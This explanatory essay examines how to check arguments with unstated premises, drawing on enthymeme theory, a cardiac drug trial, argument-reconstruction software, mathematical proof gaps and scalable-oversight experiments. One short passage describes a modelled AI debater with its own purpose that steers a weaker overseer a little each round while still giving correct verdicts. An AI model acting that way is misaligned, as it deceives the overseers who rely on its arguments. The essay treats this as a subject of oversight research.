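# Checking an argument you cannot fully follow: unstated premises and the oversight of AI reasoning

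## What it means to check an argument you cannot follow in full

Checking an argument means deciding whether to accept its conclusion based on the reasons given for it. People often do this with arguments they can only partly follow. Court staff approve claims from files they have only minutes to read, and patients agree to operations based on reasoning they could not reconstruct. A growing share of such arguments comes from AI systems, which can write faster than people can read. Here, the *checker* is whoever has to accept or reject the argument, and the *arguer* is whoever supplies it. Either can be a person or a machine.

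### One argument about a bridge

Someone says, "The bridge carried 40 tonnes yesterday, so it will carry 40 tonnes today." The first half is a *premise*, a statement the argument relies on without proving it, and the second half is the conclusion. An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is *sound* if it is valid and all its premises are true. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion if a premise is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example of a valid argument that concludes toasters are time-travel devices from the premises that all toasters are gold and that everything gold travels in time.

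The bridge argument is not valid, because a barge could have struck a pier overnight. It needs the further premise that nothing has weakened the bridge since and, strictly, the premise that an unweakened bridge will carry again what it carried before. A *gap* is a place like this, where an argument needs a step or a premise that nobody wrote out.

An *enthymeme* is an argument that leaves at least one premise, or its conclusion, unstated. Lander University's *Enthymemes* reserves the formal sense of the term for two-premise arguments with one statement missing. A conference paper, *Enthymemes* (2006), quotes a wider definition from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which the argument is invalid as written but becomes valid once the reader adds propositions "thought too obvious or apparent to require explicit statement". The arguer may be wrong to think these propositions obvious.

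Plenty of omissions do no harm. "Juan is a bachelor, so he is not married" arguably leaves out the premise that all bachelors are unmarried, and no checker will come to grief over it. The bridge premise is different because it could easily be false. (Which premise a reader should supply, when several would do, is a question on which theorists disagree.)

The bridge remark is not meant as a guarantee, but it still has a missing premise. University of Minnesota Libraries' *Evaluating Deductive Logic* distinguishes deductive arguments, whose premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion, from inductive ones, whose premises are meant only to make it probable. The remark is reasonable as an inductive argument, since bridges mostly hold up from one day to the next. Deductively valid arguments stay valid when premises are added, a property that Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and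 Argumentation* (2021) calls monotonicity. The bridge argument lacks this property, because adding "a barge hit the pier last night" defeats the case for crossing without contradicting anything the arguer said. Other arguments can be tested the same way. If a fact consistent with every written line would ruin an argument, the argument relies on something that is not written down.

### Why a checker falls short

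Some arguments are too long to check in full in the time available. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) describes how the Superior Court of Los Angeles reviews debt claims that the defendant never answered. The files average about 55 pages, and staff attorneys have around four minutes per file to verify more than a dozen legal requirements. More time would help, and so does being pointed to the right page. In a trial with 66 law students, those who had an AI assistant that cited passages in the filings were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest on requirements that take a lot of searching.

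Extra time is much less useful to a checker who lacks the concepts. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered specialist exam questions with a chatbot's help. They sometimes accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible, because they knew too little of the subject to spot the errors. A checker in that position needs teaching, an expert's help, or someone else who understands the subject and has a reason to point out the mistake.

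Unstated premises are a separate problem, and they can defeat a checker who has both the time and the concepts to follow an argument. Suppose the arguer replaces the remark about the bridge with a 200-line report giving yesterday's axle weights, strain readings and deflection at midspan, and the checker is a structural engineer with a free week. She recomputes every figure and finds no mistakes. Whether the bridge will hold today still depends on what happened overnight, which the report leaves out. Checking an argument line by line finds errors in what it states, and this report has none. A good engineer may well think to ask what happened overnight, but asking that goes beyond following the argument.

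The Los Angeles court can partly avoid this problem because California law lists in advance what a company that buys debts must show, including the chain of ownership since the original creditor wrote the debt off. A reviewer can check the company's case against that list and notice if a link in the chain is missing. Few arguments come with such a list, and new mathematical proofs and research produced by AI systems don't.

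### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone checking an argument may want to know whether the conclusion is true, whether this argument establishes it, or whether the arguer is reliable. People often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

Driving a 40-tonne lorry over the bridge this afternoon would show that the conclusion was true, but it wouldn't make the argument any stronger. Nor is a flaw in an argument a reason to reject its conclusion, since bad arguments for true statements are easy to come by, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. *A Framework for Evaluating*, a textbook chapter from University of Minnesota Libraries, gives students a form with headings for the truth of the premises, the logic and the soundness of the argument. It deliberately has no heading for the truth of the conclusion. The chapter also has a verdict,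 "sound but not shown", for chains of argument in which a later step is fine but an earlier one isn't. In its example, someone reasons that lifeguards must be extremely good-looking, so few people qualify, so most people should look for other summer work. The last step is fine because few people do qualify, but the reason given for that is silly.

The answers to these questions affect one another. The same chapter advises anyone who judges an argument sound but still doubts its conclusion to look for a flaw they missed. An inspector's thirty-year record of good judgment also gives the checker some reason to believe the inspector before reading the argument.

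Reliable verdicts offer only limited reassurance, though. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) models an AI system that argues before a weaker overseer and also has a purpose of its own. Many sets of acceptable claims would win the argument, so the system can pick one that also serves that purpose. In the model, what the system slips to the overseer in each round can be tiny, yet the total still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The verdict is still correct, so an overseer who checked only whether the conclusion was true would find nothing wrong.

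Institutions also confuse the questions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, objects that developers often cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what the human verifies, what they can see, or how anyone tracks their accuracy. If the reviewer signed because the system is usually right, the signature reflects the system's record, but readers will take it to mean that somebody checked the result.

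### Accepting what is false, rejecting what is true

A *false acceptance* is accepting a false claim, and a *false rejection* is rejecting a true one. Either error is easy to avoid on its own, since a checker who accepts everything never makes a false rejection, so a checking procedure needs a limit on each. Under the convention Holland and colleagues use, a randomised procedure decides a question if it outputs yes with probability above 2/3 when the right answer is yes, and below 1/3 when it is no. Computer scientists often call the limit on false acceptances "soundness", but *false-acceptance bound* is a safer name because it avoids confusion with sound arguments.

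How strict the limits should be depends on what the errors cost. Let $p$ be the checker's probability that the claim is true, $A$ the cost of a false acceptance and $R$ the cost of a false rejection. Accepting has an expected cost of $(1-p)A$ and rejecting has an expected cost of $pR$, so accepting is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{A}{A+R}.$$

If a collapsed bridge is 99 times as bad as a needless detour, the checker should be more than 99% sure before letting the lorry cross. If the lorry is carrying a hospital's last generator and there is no other road, stopping it needlessly does more harm, so $R$ rises. If $R$ is a third of $A$, the harm of a collapse, the threshold drops to 75%, even though the argument and the evidence are the same.

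Some missed errors do more harm than others, even within one file. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have stopped the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum, and 32% had errors that called for an amended filing. If the court misses a paperwork error, someone has to correct it, but if it misses an expired debt, a person can lose part of their wages. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in that court, so they will rarely catch the mistake. The audit covered only cases the court had approved, so the figures can measure false acceptances but not how often the court rejected good claims.

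### When the arguer is the stronger party

*Scalable oversight* means methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system. Bowman and colleagues noted in 2022 that no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities, so researchers were studying the problem ahead of time.

This situation has already arisen, at least in mathematics. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underpins modern physics, has a firm mathematical foundation. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the proof is 1,147 pages long and OpenAI has not released it. A committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with the proof, and its members say they would first "like to be convinced that it is correct".

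Length is the obvious obstacle there, but in another case the obstacle seems to be understanding. OpenAI also presented a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central open problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the result had spared him some technical difficulties in his own work, but that he still did not know whether anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times report. The proof had not yet passed review at the time of that report. If it turns out to be wrong, the error will also affect other people's work that already relies on it. There is also a lot of this material to check. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI published 722 preprints on 6 October and withdrew three the next day.

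### How researchers test oversight

To test an oversight method, researchers need cases where someone knows the right answer and the overseer doesn't. The usual design, called *sandwiching* after a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, places an AI system between non-experts and experts. The non-experts, who could not do the task reliably alone, use the method to get good work out of the system without consulting the experts. At the end, the experts judge how well the non-experts did. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) also measures success by the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve.

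Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version that used answer keys instead of the experts. One task was MMLU, a set of exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other was QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each question. The study tested about the simplest method possible, in which participants talked to a chatbot and then chose an answer.

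| Percentage of answers correct | MMLU | QuALITY, timed |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Chatbot alone, best setting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the chatbot | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| The same, combining four people's votes | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0 | 93.5 |

On MMLU, individual participants using the chatbot closed a little over half of the gap between people working alone and the expert figure, and about 40% of the gap between the chatbot alone and the expert figure. The study was small, with four people counted per task. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which no overseer of a truly superior system can expect. Their confidence also exceeded their accuracy. When the combined vote on an MMLU answer had 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time.

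Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the same data and found that on MMLU the assisted participants were less likely to be right when they talked with the chatbot for more than one turn. That pattern is consistent with people answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. A person and a chatbot working this way can outscore either one alone without anyone evaluating an argument, but their advantage shrinks as the chatbot becomes able to answer every question the person can. In the paper's own experiments, which used questions chosen to be hard for people without specialist knowledge, the simple forms of help tested gave no overall advantage. In one experiment, participants did research online and became more confident in the AI system's answers, including the wrong ones.

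Newer experiments try to control for participants' prior beliefs. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, both before and after hearing from an AI system, and arranged for about half of them to start from a mistaken general belief. Hearing one AI adviser argue for one answer barely changed accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Hearing two AI debaters argue for opposite answers raised it from 41.3% to 57.6%. That is a real gain, but the final accuracy is only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from random guessing.

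A more serious limit is that sandwiching needs someone who knows the answer, and nobody outside the committee can look at the Yang-Mills proof yet. People have to test a method on easier questions before relying on it for harder ones, and its success may not carry over. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites measurements across four games in which every oversight method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

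The tests also provide little evidence about unstated premises. In the 2022 study, the timed stories recreated the problem of length and the exam questions recreated the problem of missing concepts, but neither task was designed to hide a premise. Because an answer key scores only the verdict, someone who accepts a true conclusion from an argument with a missing premise gets full marks. That person would also accept the argument if the missing premise were false.

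## Writing out the missing premises

The obvious response to an unstated premise is to state it. Philosophers call this *reconstructing* the argument, and critical-thinking courses teach some version of the following procedure.

1. State the conclusion and list the reasons the arguer gives for it.
2. Ask what else must be true for those reasons to establish the conclusion.
3. Write that down as a full sentence.
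4. Test whether the conclusion now follows from everything on the list. If it doesn't, go back to step 2.
5. Ask whether each added sentence is true.

Step 2 is easier if the checker imagines that the stated reason is true but the conclusion is false, and asks how that could have happened. This is how the checker thinks of the barge, and so finds the premise that nothing has weakened the bridge since yesterday. In step 4, the checker finds that the conclusion still needs the other premise, about unweakened bridges, and in step 5 someone goes to look at the piers.

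Let $P$ be the stated premises and $c$ the conclusion, and let $P \vdash c$ mean "$P$ entails $c$". The argument has a gap when $P \nvdash c$, and the task is to find additional premises $D$ such that $P \cup D \vdash c$.

In practice, people repeat the steps several times. *DeepA2* (Betz and Richardson, 2021) describes a loop in which a first draft of the argument changes how the analyst reads the text, and the rereading changes the draft. The rebuilt argument should be logically correct and still recognisable as the argument in the text. These aims often conflict, and an analyst who cares only about the logic may end up with a good argument that differs from the one in the text.

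### Why validity is too easy to get

Step 4 offers less protection than it appears to, because any argument can pass it. For example, "The moon is full, so the bridge will hold" becomes valid once we add the premise "If the moon is full, the bridge will hold". The same method works for every $P$ and $c$, because $P$ together with "if $P$ then $c$" always entails $c$. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, call this the standard objection to judging a reconstruction by its validity, and cite the argumentation theorists Trudy Govier and David Hitchcock for it.

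This trivial conditional is also the weakest repair there is. Whenever some additions $D$ make the argument valid, $D$ alone entails the conditional:

$$P \cup D \vdash c \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D \vdash (P \rightarrow c).$$

So if the conditional is false, every possible repair contains a falsehood, and the checker can stop looking for a better one. But the trivial repair only turns the original problem into that of checking a new premise, the conditional, which is no easier. Logicians count "if $P$ then $c$" as false only when $P$ is true and $c$ is false, so once the checker has accepted the stated premises, the conditional is true exactly when the conclusion is.

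Adding a missing premise helps only if the checker can judge that premise without first settling the conclusion. For example, an inspector can check the premise "Nothing has weakened the bridge since yesterday" without driving a lorry across.

Betz and Richardson trained a language model, ArgumentAnalyst, to turn any text into a valid argument, even a text whose reasoning is plainly fallacious. On unfamiliar subjects, 70% of its reconstructions were valid. By pooling several attempts per text, they could get a valid version of almost every text in their artificial test set. The validity of a reconstruction doesn't help to diagnose fallacies in the original text, though Betz and Richardson report that other signs in the model's output do.

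### Ruling out the trivial repairs

Theorists have proposed several constraints on what may go into $D$. The oldest comes from one reading of Aristotle. According to Pastor and Oostdijk, the classicist Myles Burnyeat argued in 1994 that by "enthymeme" Aristotle meant an argument built on what an audience already believes. Textbooks long defined an enthymeme as a syllogism with a piece missing, but Burnyeat argued that early commentators may have altered the passage behind that definition. On his reading, the missing premise must be a shared belief, which rules out the one about the moon.

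Shared beliefs can be false, and people examine them less carefully when nobody states them. Pastor and Oostdijk cite a study of Italian campaign slogans from 2006. Voters mostly did not challenge contestable claims when a slogan only implied them, but objected at once when pilot versions stated the same claims outright. This is a good reason to write down even the premises that seem too obvious to mention.

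Stephen Toulmin, in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), asked for a *warrant*, a general rule that permits a step from one kind of fact to another. His example is "Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably Harry is a British subject." The warrant is that people born in Bermuda are generally British subjects. The nationality statutes are what Toulmin called its backing, and it has known exceptions, such as a child whose parents were both foreigners. A checker can look up the rule, the statutes and the exceptions, whereas the premise "If Harry was born in Bermuda, then Harry is British" covers only Harry's case.

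Hitchcock's proposal, from 1985, is close to a recipe. Start from the trivial conditional, find a term that occurs in both the premises and the conclusion, and generalise over it:

$$F(a) \rightarrow G(a) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \forall x\,\bigl(F(x) \rightarrow G(x)\bigr).$$

For the bridge, this gives "any bridge that carried 40 tonnes yesterday will carry 40 tonnes today". Other bridges now count as evidence, and a single collapse refutes the premise. The recipe produces nothing for the argument from the full moon, because the moon appears only in the premise and the bridge only in the conclusion, so there is no shared term to generalise. The analyst can also choose how far to generalise. Each further step, such as generalising over the load or the day, makes the premise broader and more likely to be false.

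Douglas Walton's *argumentation schemes* are common patterns of argument, each of which holds only if there is no evidence against it. One of Pastor and Oostdijk's examples is a tweet arguing that nobody had proven a vaccine would prevent infection, because the US health official Deborah Birx had said so. The tweet fits the scheme "argument from position to know", which supplies the missing premise that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. Each scheme also comes with critical questions. *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* (Hoffmann and Catrambone, 2023) lists the ones for this scheme: whether the source is in a position to know, is honest and reliable, and really said it.

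These questions may be the most useful part for a checker, since some of them cover things the argument never mentions. Hoffmann and Catrambone point out several problems with relying on them. The standard catalogue has about sixty schemes, or roughly a hundred with the variants, and still leaves out patterns used in particular sciences. Theorists disagree about which questions belong to which scheme, and it often isn't obvious which scheme an argument fits.

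Finally, the *principle of charity* tells the analyst to choose the strongest and most plausible reconstruction the text allows. Sometimes more than one qualifies. Betz and Richardson discuss a text that argues that destroying human embryos is unethical because killing innocent human beings is wrong. One reconstruction adds the premise "the human embryo is an innocent human being". The other adds a conditional, that killing a human embryo is wrong if killing innocent human beings is. Betz and Richardson call the two equally legitimate, and as readings of the text they may be. But the first is much better for a checker because it states the disputed claim, while the second is the trivial conditional again and leaves that claim unstated.

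Charitable reading helps a checker avoid attacking something the arguer never meant. But when the aim is to decide whether to accept an argument, a checker who keeps supplying the best available premise may end up accepting it because of their own repairs. If the arguer is available, it is safer to ask which premise they meant and whether they will stand by it.

### Whether to make every argument deductive

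*Deductivists* hold that reconstructing an argument should always produce a valid one. This appeals to a checker because a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, so every doubt about the conclusion becomes a doubt about a premise on a single list.

Most theorists now reject validity as the test of a good argument, according to Hoffmann and Catrambone. Strong inductive arguments are good without being valid, and some valid arguments are useless, such as inferring that Marie Curie was a physicist from the premise that she and Pierre both were. Forcing an inductive argument into deductive form can also make it worse. The remark about the bridge is sensible as it stands. Adding the premise "Any bridge that carried 40 tonnes yesterday will carry 40 tonnes today" makes it valid, but that premise is false because bridges do occasionally fail overnight.

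Much of this conflict goes away if the added premises are about the case at hand and the checker gives each one a probability. The logician Ernest Adams showed that in a valid argument the doubt about the conclusion cannot exceed the doubts about the premises added together:

$$1-\Pr(c) \;\le\; \sum_i \bigl(1-\Pr(p_i)\bigr).$$

Suppose the engineer is 99% sure of yesterday's load, is 98% sure that nothing has weakened the bridge since, and treats the other premises as certain. Then she can be at least 97% sure the bridge will hold. That is below the 99% threshold worked out earlier for an ordinary lorry, but high enough to let the lorry carrying the hospital's generator cross. The argument is still inductive, and she has used the deductive form only to keep track of her doubts.

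Pastor and Oostdijk reach a similar compromise. They split the additions into missing facts, $\Delta_P$, and conditionals that spell out an argumentation scheme, $\Delta_R$, and call the reconstruction complete when

$$P \cup \Delta_P \cup \Delta_R \vdash c.$$

They say that validity shows only that a reconstruction is complete, since a complete reconstruction can still misread the text. That seems the right weight to give validity. The checker can use it to tell when the list of premises is long enough to support the conclusion, but has to judge the quality of the list separately.

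### Where the writing-out has to stop

Someone determined to leave nothing unstated will run into a puzzle that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 as "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles". Achilles offers the Tortoise a small piece of Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

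The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet Z, and asks Achilles to write down the premise that connects them: (C) if A and B are true, Z must be true. Once Achilles has done so, the Tortoise accepts C but still won't accept Z, because Achilles has not written down the next premise: (D) if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later they are still adding premises, and the notebook holds a thousand and one steps.

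Each line Achilles adds is the trivial conditional that if the premises so far are true, then Z is true. But Z already followed from A and B, so C is a truth of logic, and adding it doesn't change what follows from the premises. The Tortoise refuses to draw inferences, and another premise can't fix that. We accept a premise as true but act on a rule of inference, so if every rule were turned into a premise, nobody could reach a conclusion.

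The checker can stop adding premises when the only ones left are guaranteed by logic alone. "Nothing has weakened the bridge" could be false, so it belongs on the list. Toulmin's warrants belong there too, because although people use them as rules when arguing, they can also be false. The one about Bermuda, for example, would become false if the law changed. Specialists, including mathematicians, also treat many substantive steps as rules of their field, and an outsider reading their work may not notice those steps.

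### Drugs that stopped the extra beats

In the 1980s cardiologists had an argument for treating heart-attack survivors that depended on a premise of this sort. According to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large body of research showed that survivors with many extra heartbeats, out of step with the regular rhythm, ran an unusually high risk of sudden death. Doctors also had drugs that suppressed those beats. Written out, the argument runs:

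- *Stated:* Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly.
- *Stated:* Encainide, flecainide and moricizine suppress extra beats.
- *Unstated:* In these patients, a drug that suppresses the extra beats reduces deaths.
- *Conclusion:* Giving these patients the drugs will reduce deaths.

The unstated premise depends on at least two claims. The extra beats must be a cause of the deaths, since otherwise both might result from damage to the heart. And the drugs must not do some other harm that cancels the benefit.

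A related belief led some researchers to turn away from beta blockers. In a recollection published by the James Lind Library, one researcher describes a "fashion (based on inadequately tested theory)" for believing that a drug had to suppress such "warning" arrhythmias to reduce deaths. When his group found that beta blockers had little effect on the rhythm, they lost interest in them and turned to a new anti-arrhythmic drug. Trials later showed that beta blockers do save lives after a heart attack. An unstated belief that suppressing the arrhythmias is necessary can lead people to reject treatments that work, just as the belief that it is enough can lead them to accept treatments that don't.

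The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats saves lives. Its patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour, according to the American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010). The trial excluded people whose arrhythmias made them faint. By March 1989 it had recruited 2,309 patients, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989). Doctors first gave each patient one or more of the three drugs to see whether the extra beats would subside. The beats subsided in 1,727 patients (75%), whom the investigators then randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo.

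After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final analysis, which NEJM Journal Watch summarises, included slightly more patients. The deaths in that analysis break down as follows.

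| Deaths in the final analysis | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| From arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| From causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The first stated premise was well established, and the second held for the patients compared, because the trial randomised only those whose extra beats had already subsided on a drug. The unstated premise failed. If suppression had merely been useless, the two groups would have died at about the same rate. The excess deaths among patients on the drugs mean that the drugs themselves did harm, by a mechanism the investigators could not identify. This comparison can't settle whether the extra beats also cause deaths.

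The investigators were aware of the premise. The *Preliminary report* says that nobody knew whether the drugs reduced the risk. Writing the premise down showed them what to test, but they needed a randomised trial to find out that it was false. They then continued with moricizine alone. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the entry rules to look for patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. They stopped the moricizine study early too.

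Other people have since used the trial as a premise in their own arguments, some of which also leave premises unstated. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, objects that doctors extended the result to patients with different heart conditions, such as diseases of the heart muscle, without direct data. That inference needs the premise that those patients would respond as heart-attack survivors did. The *Preliminary report* had warned that nobody knew whether the results applied to other patients.

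### Programs that supply premises

Writing out premises by hand is slow. Pastor and Oostdijk's trained annotators completed about seven and a half tweets an hour, and most found more than two hours a day excruciating. The resulting corpus has 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. At least three people independently judged whether each tweet contained an enthymeme (an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion) and, if it did, wrote out the full argument. In the final labels, 439 tweets had an unstated premise, 63 had an unstated conclusion and 980 had neither. In one example from the guidelines, someone refuses the vaccine because they want to have babies one day, and the unstated premise is that vaccines cause infertility.

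The annotators often disagreed about whether anything was missing. Their overall agreement was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Individual batches ranged from 0.324 to 0.759, depending largely on who was in the group. Some of the disagreement came from fatigue, and some from people filling the same gap in different but defensible ways.

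Pastor and Oostdijk then trained a language model to detect enthymemes. On 149 tweets it had not seen, their best version found 71% of the enthymemes, and 54% of the tweets it flagged contained one. Its overall accuracy was 68.9%, only slightly better than the 66% or so that a program would get by always answering "none". It also detects only that something is missing and does not identify what. The corpus can't be used to test how well anyone handles several missing propositions at once, because the guidelines allow only one per tweet, apart from common-sense ones.

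Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, go further and generate the premises. They give a language model, DeepSeek v3.2, a premise and a claim, and it writes a chain of one to three short statements leading from the premise to the claim. A parser converts each sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, and another program turns the graph into a logical formula. Separate sentences rarely use identical words, so the system treats two elements as the same if they score high enough on a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. "A tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" score 0.85 and count as a match.

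The last step uses a SAT solver, a program that works out whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. To test whether premises $\phi$ entail a claim $\psi$, the solver looks for an assignment that satisfies $\phi \wedge \neg\psi$, meaning one that makes the premises true and the claim false. If there isn't one, the premises entail the claim.

Feng and Hunter tested the system on two existing datasets. ARCT consists of debate claims, each with one correct and one incorrect candidate for the missing premise. ANLI consists of pairs of events from short stories, each with a better and a worse explanation of how one led to the other. The table shows how often the system found an entailment when it should have.

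| Added premises | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.276 |
| The dataset's own correct premise | 0.520 | 0.292 |
| One generated step | 0.624 | 0.480 |
| Two generated steps | 0.660 | 0.496 |
| Three generated steps | 0.716 | 0.560 |

There are reasons to be cautious about this rise. The figures cover only items whose right answer is "entailment", so a program that always gave that answer would score 1. The system found an entailment in half of the ANLI items with no premise added, although the start of a story hardly ever entails its ending, so its matching of similar phrases must be very permissive. The datasets' own premises barely helped, and the generated ones probably did better because the language model was given the claim and could use matching words. F1, a fairer score that also penalises wrongly reported entailments, was 0.67 on ANLI and 0.58 on ARCT with three steps,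 where 1 is perfect.

The translation into logic can also remove the gap it is supposed to expose. The graphs don't record verb tense, so without the words "yesterday" and "today", both halves of the bridge argument would become the same formula. The solver would then report that the conclusion follows.

*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), a successor study, applies the method to whole maps of arguments. It uses 112 short texts in which experts marked which segments support or attack which others. Feng and Hunter drew 420 pairs of segments from these texts, divided equally between support, attack and no relation, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The system classified 42.6% of the pairs correctly with no added premises, 51.2% with one and 55.5% with a chain of four.

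In this experiment, the language model receives the correct label, "support" or "attack", before it writes premises to fit. It writes none for unrelated pairs. This setup is reasonable if the aim is to explain a link that an expert has already found, but a checker usually wants to know whether there is a link, and the experiment doesn't test that.

Neither system checks whether the premises it adds are true. To get from "landfills produce a lot of odor" to "landfills are bad for handling our trash", the language model wrote a chain that starts with the claim that odor indicates poor decomposition, then moves to harmful gases and human health. The solver tests only whether the formulas connect. In the earlier study, the same model also wrote, on request, a second chain from each premise that led away from the claim, so it can evidently produce fluent steps in either direction. Betz and Richardson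 noted in 2021 that their framework also could not check whether the premises it supplied were plausible.

### Supplying a premise without knowing the field

An outsider can still find some gaps by reading the conclusion carefully. Hoffmann and Catrambone give the example of the economist Nicholas Stern's claim that the benefits of strong, early action on climate change far outweigh the costs of not acting. This claim compares acting with not acting, so the premises have to cover both, and anyone who understands the sentence can see if one is missing.

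The premises behind the figures are much harder to see. Stern's team valued future costs and benefits using a discount rate of 1.4%, a choice other economists have challenged. A reader unfamiliar with discount rates probably won't think to ask about it, and can't judge whether 1.4% is reasonable even if someone points it out.

The heart drugs raise the same difficulty, and there it is worse. An outsider in 1985 could have followed all five steps, written "a drug that suppresses the extra beats reduces deaths", and correctly found that the argument was now valid. They would have found nothing else missing. The premise sounds like common sense unless you know that drugs for irregular heartbeats can themselves disturb the rhythm. Knowing this makes it easier to split the premise in two and ask about other harms.

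The linguist Anne Reboul, whom Pastor and Oostdijk cite, argues that people believe an unstated claim more readily because they have to reconstruct it themselves and so think of it as their own. If she is right, an outsider who writes out a missing premise should be more suspicious of it than of anything the arguer wrote down, and should mark it as unchecked until someone who knows the field has looked at it.

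## How specialists check proofs that leave steps out

Mathematicians hold arguments to a stricter standard than almost anyone, yet their published proofs omit most of the steps. A complete derivation would justify every line by an axiom or a rule of logic, which would make it extremely long. Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of French mathematicians who tried to rebuild their subject from set theory, guessed that writing the number 1 in their formal language would take tens of thousands of symbols. The logician Adrian Mathias later put the figure at more than 4.5 trillion.

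Authors therefore write for readers who can supply what they leave out, and deciding what to leave out takes work. Andersen, Johansen and Sørensen interviewed a PhD student and his supervisor for *Mathematicians Writing for Mathematicians*. The two spent two years revising the student's very detailed first draft for expert readers. An outsider reading such a paper will find gaps that its intended readers would hardly notice.

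### Gaps that authors leave on purpose

The usual classification of these gaps comes from Fallis (2003), in *Intentional gaps in mathematical proofs*:

- An *enthymematic gap* is a place where the author has a full argument in mind but has not written all of it down.
- An *untraversed gap* is a place where the author has never checked directly that a step follows by basic inferences. Someone who writes "the other case is similar" without working through the other case leaves one.
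- An *inferential gap* is a place where the argument the author has in mind does not work.

The phrase "it is easy to see that" can hide any of these gaps. The author can quickly close an enthymematic gap by writing out the missing steps, but an inferential gap needs a new argument, which may not exist. Some untraversed gaps are universal, meaning that neither the author nor anyone else in the field has checked them.

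Fallis used the classification to defend proofs that establish a theorem only with very high probability. He argued that mathematicians already tolerate steps that nobody has checked, so they can't reject a probabilistic proof merely for leaving something unchecked. Kenny Easwaran replied in 2009 that an acceptable gap is one that a relevant expert could fill just by thinking about the written proof. A probabilistic proof fails this test because the reader has to trust that the author chose the numbers at random. Easwaran's test is useful to a checker, but it protects only a reader who is a relevant expert.

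Referees apply something like this test, but unevenly. Mathematics journals usually send a paper to a single referee, who may not check every line. Andersen (2020), in *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, concludes from interviews with mathematicians that refereeing limits the number of certain intentional gaps in published proofs. Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 journal editors, collected more than 100 referee reports and other letters, and found that mathematicians value peer review because it "adds a bit of certainty" but do not treat it as a guarantee. People involved in a review sometimes disagree about whether an argument has a substantial gap, and so about whether it is a proof.

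### Whether an informal proof stands in for a formal one

If a written proof leaves steps out, something beyond the text has to explain why it is good evidence for the theorem. The standard view, as *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019) calls it, is that a proof is rigorous if someone could translate it into a formal one. Bourbaki thought this translation would take only patience. When someone doubts a passage, mathematicians rewrite it in more and more detail until everyone agrees that adding more would be pointless.

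Jody Azzouni argued in 2004 that an ordinary proof *indicates* a formal derivation that a machine could check, even if nobody ever writes the derivation down. This would explain why mathematicians agree about proofs far more than other scholars agree about arguments.

Yehuda Rav disagreed with Azzouni, pointing out that mathematicians judged proofs successfully for centuries before anyone had a formal system. In 1999 he had also argued that mathematics would suffer if people stopped writing proofs and instead consulted an imaginary oracle that could instantly determine whether any mathematical statement is true, because proofs contain the methods that mathematicians reuse. Fenner Tanswell raised a different problem in 2015: one informal proof can correspond to many quite different derivations, and it is unclear which of them the proof indicates.

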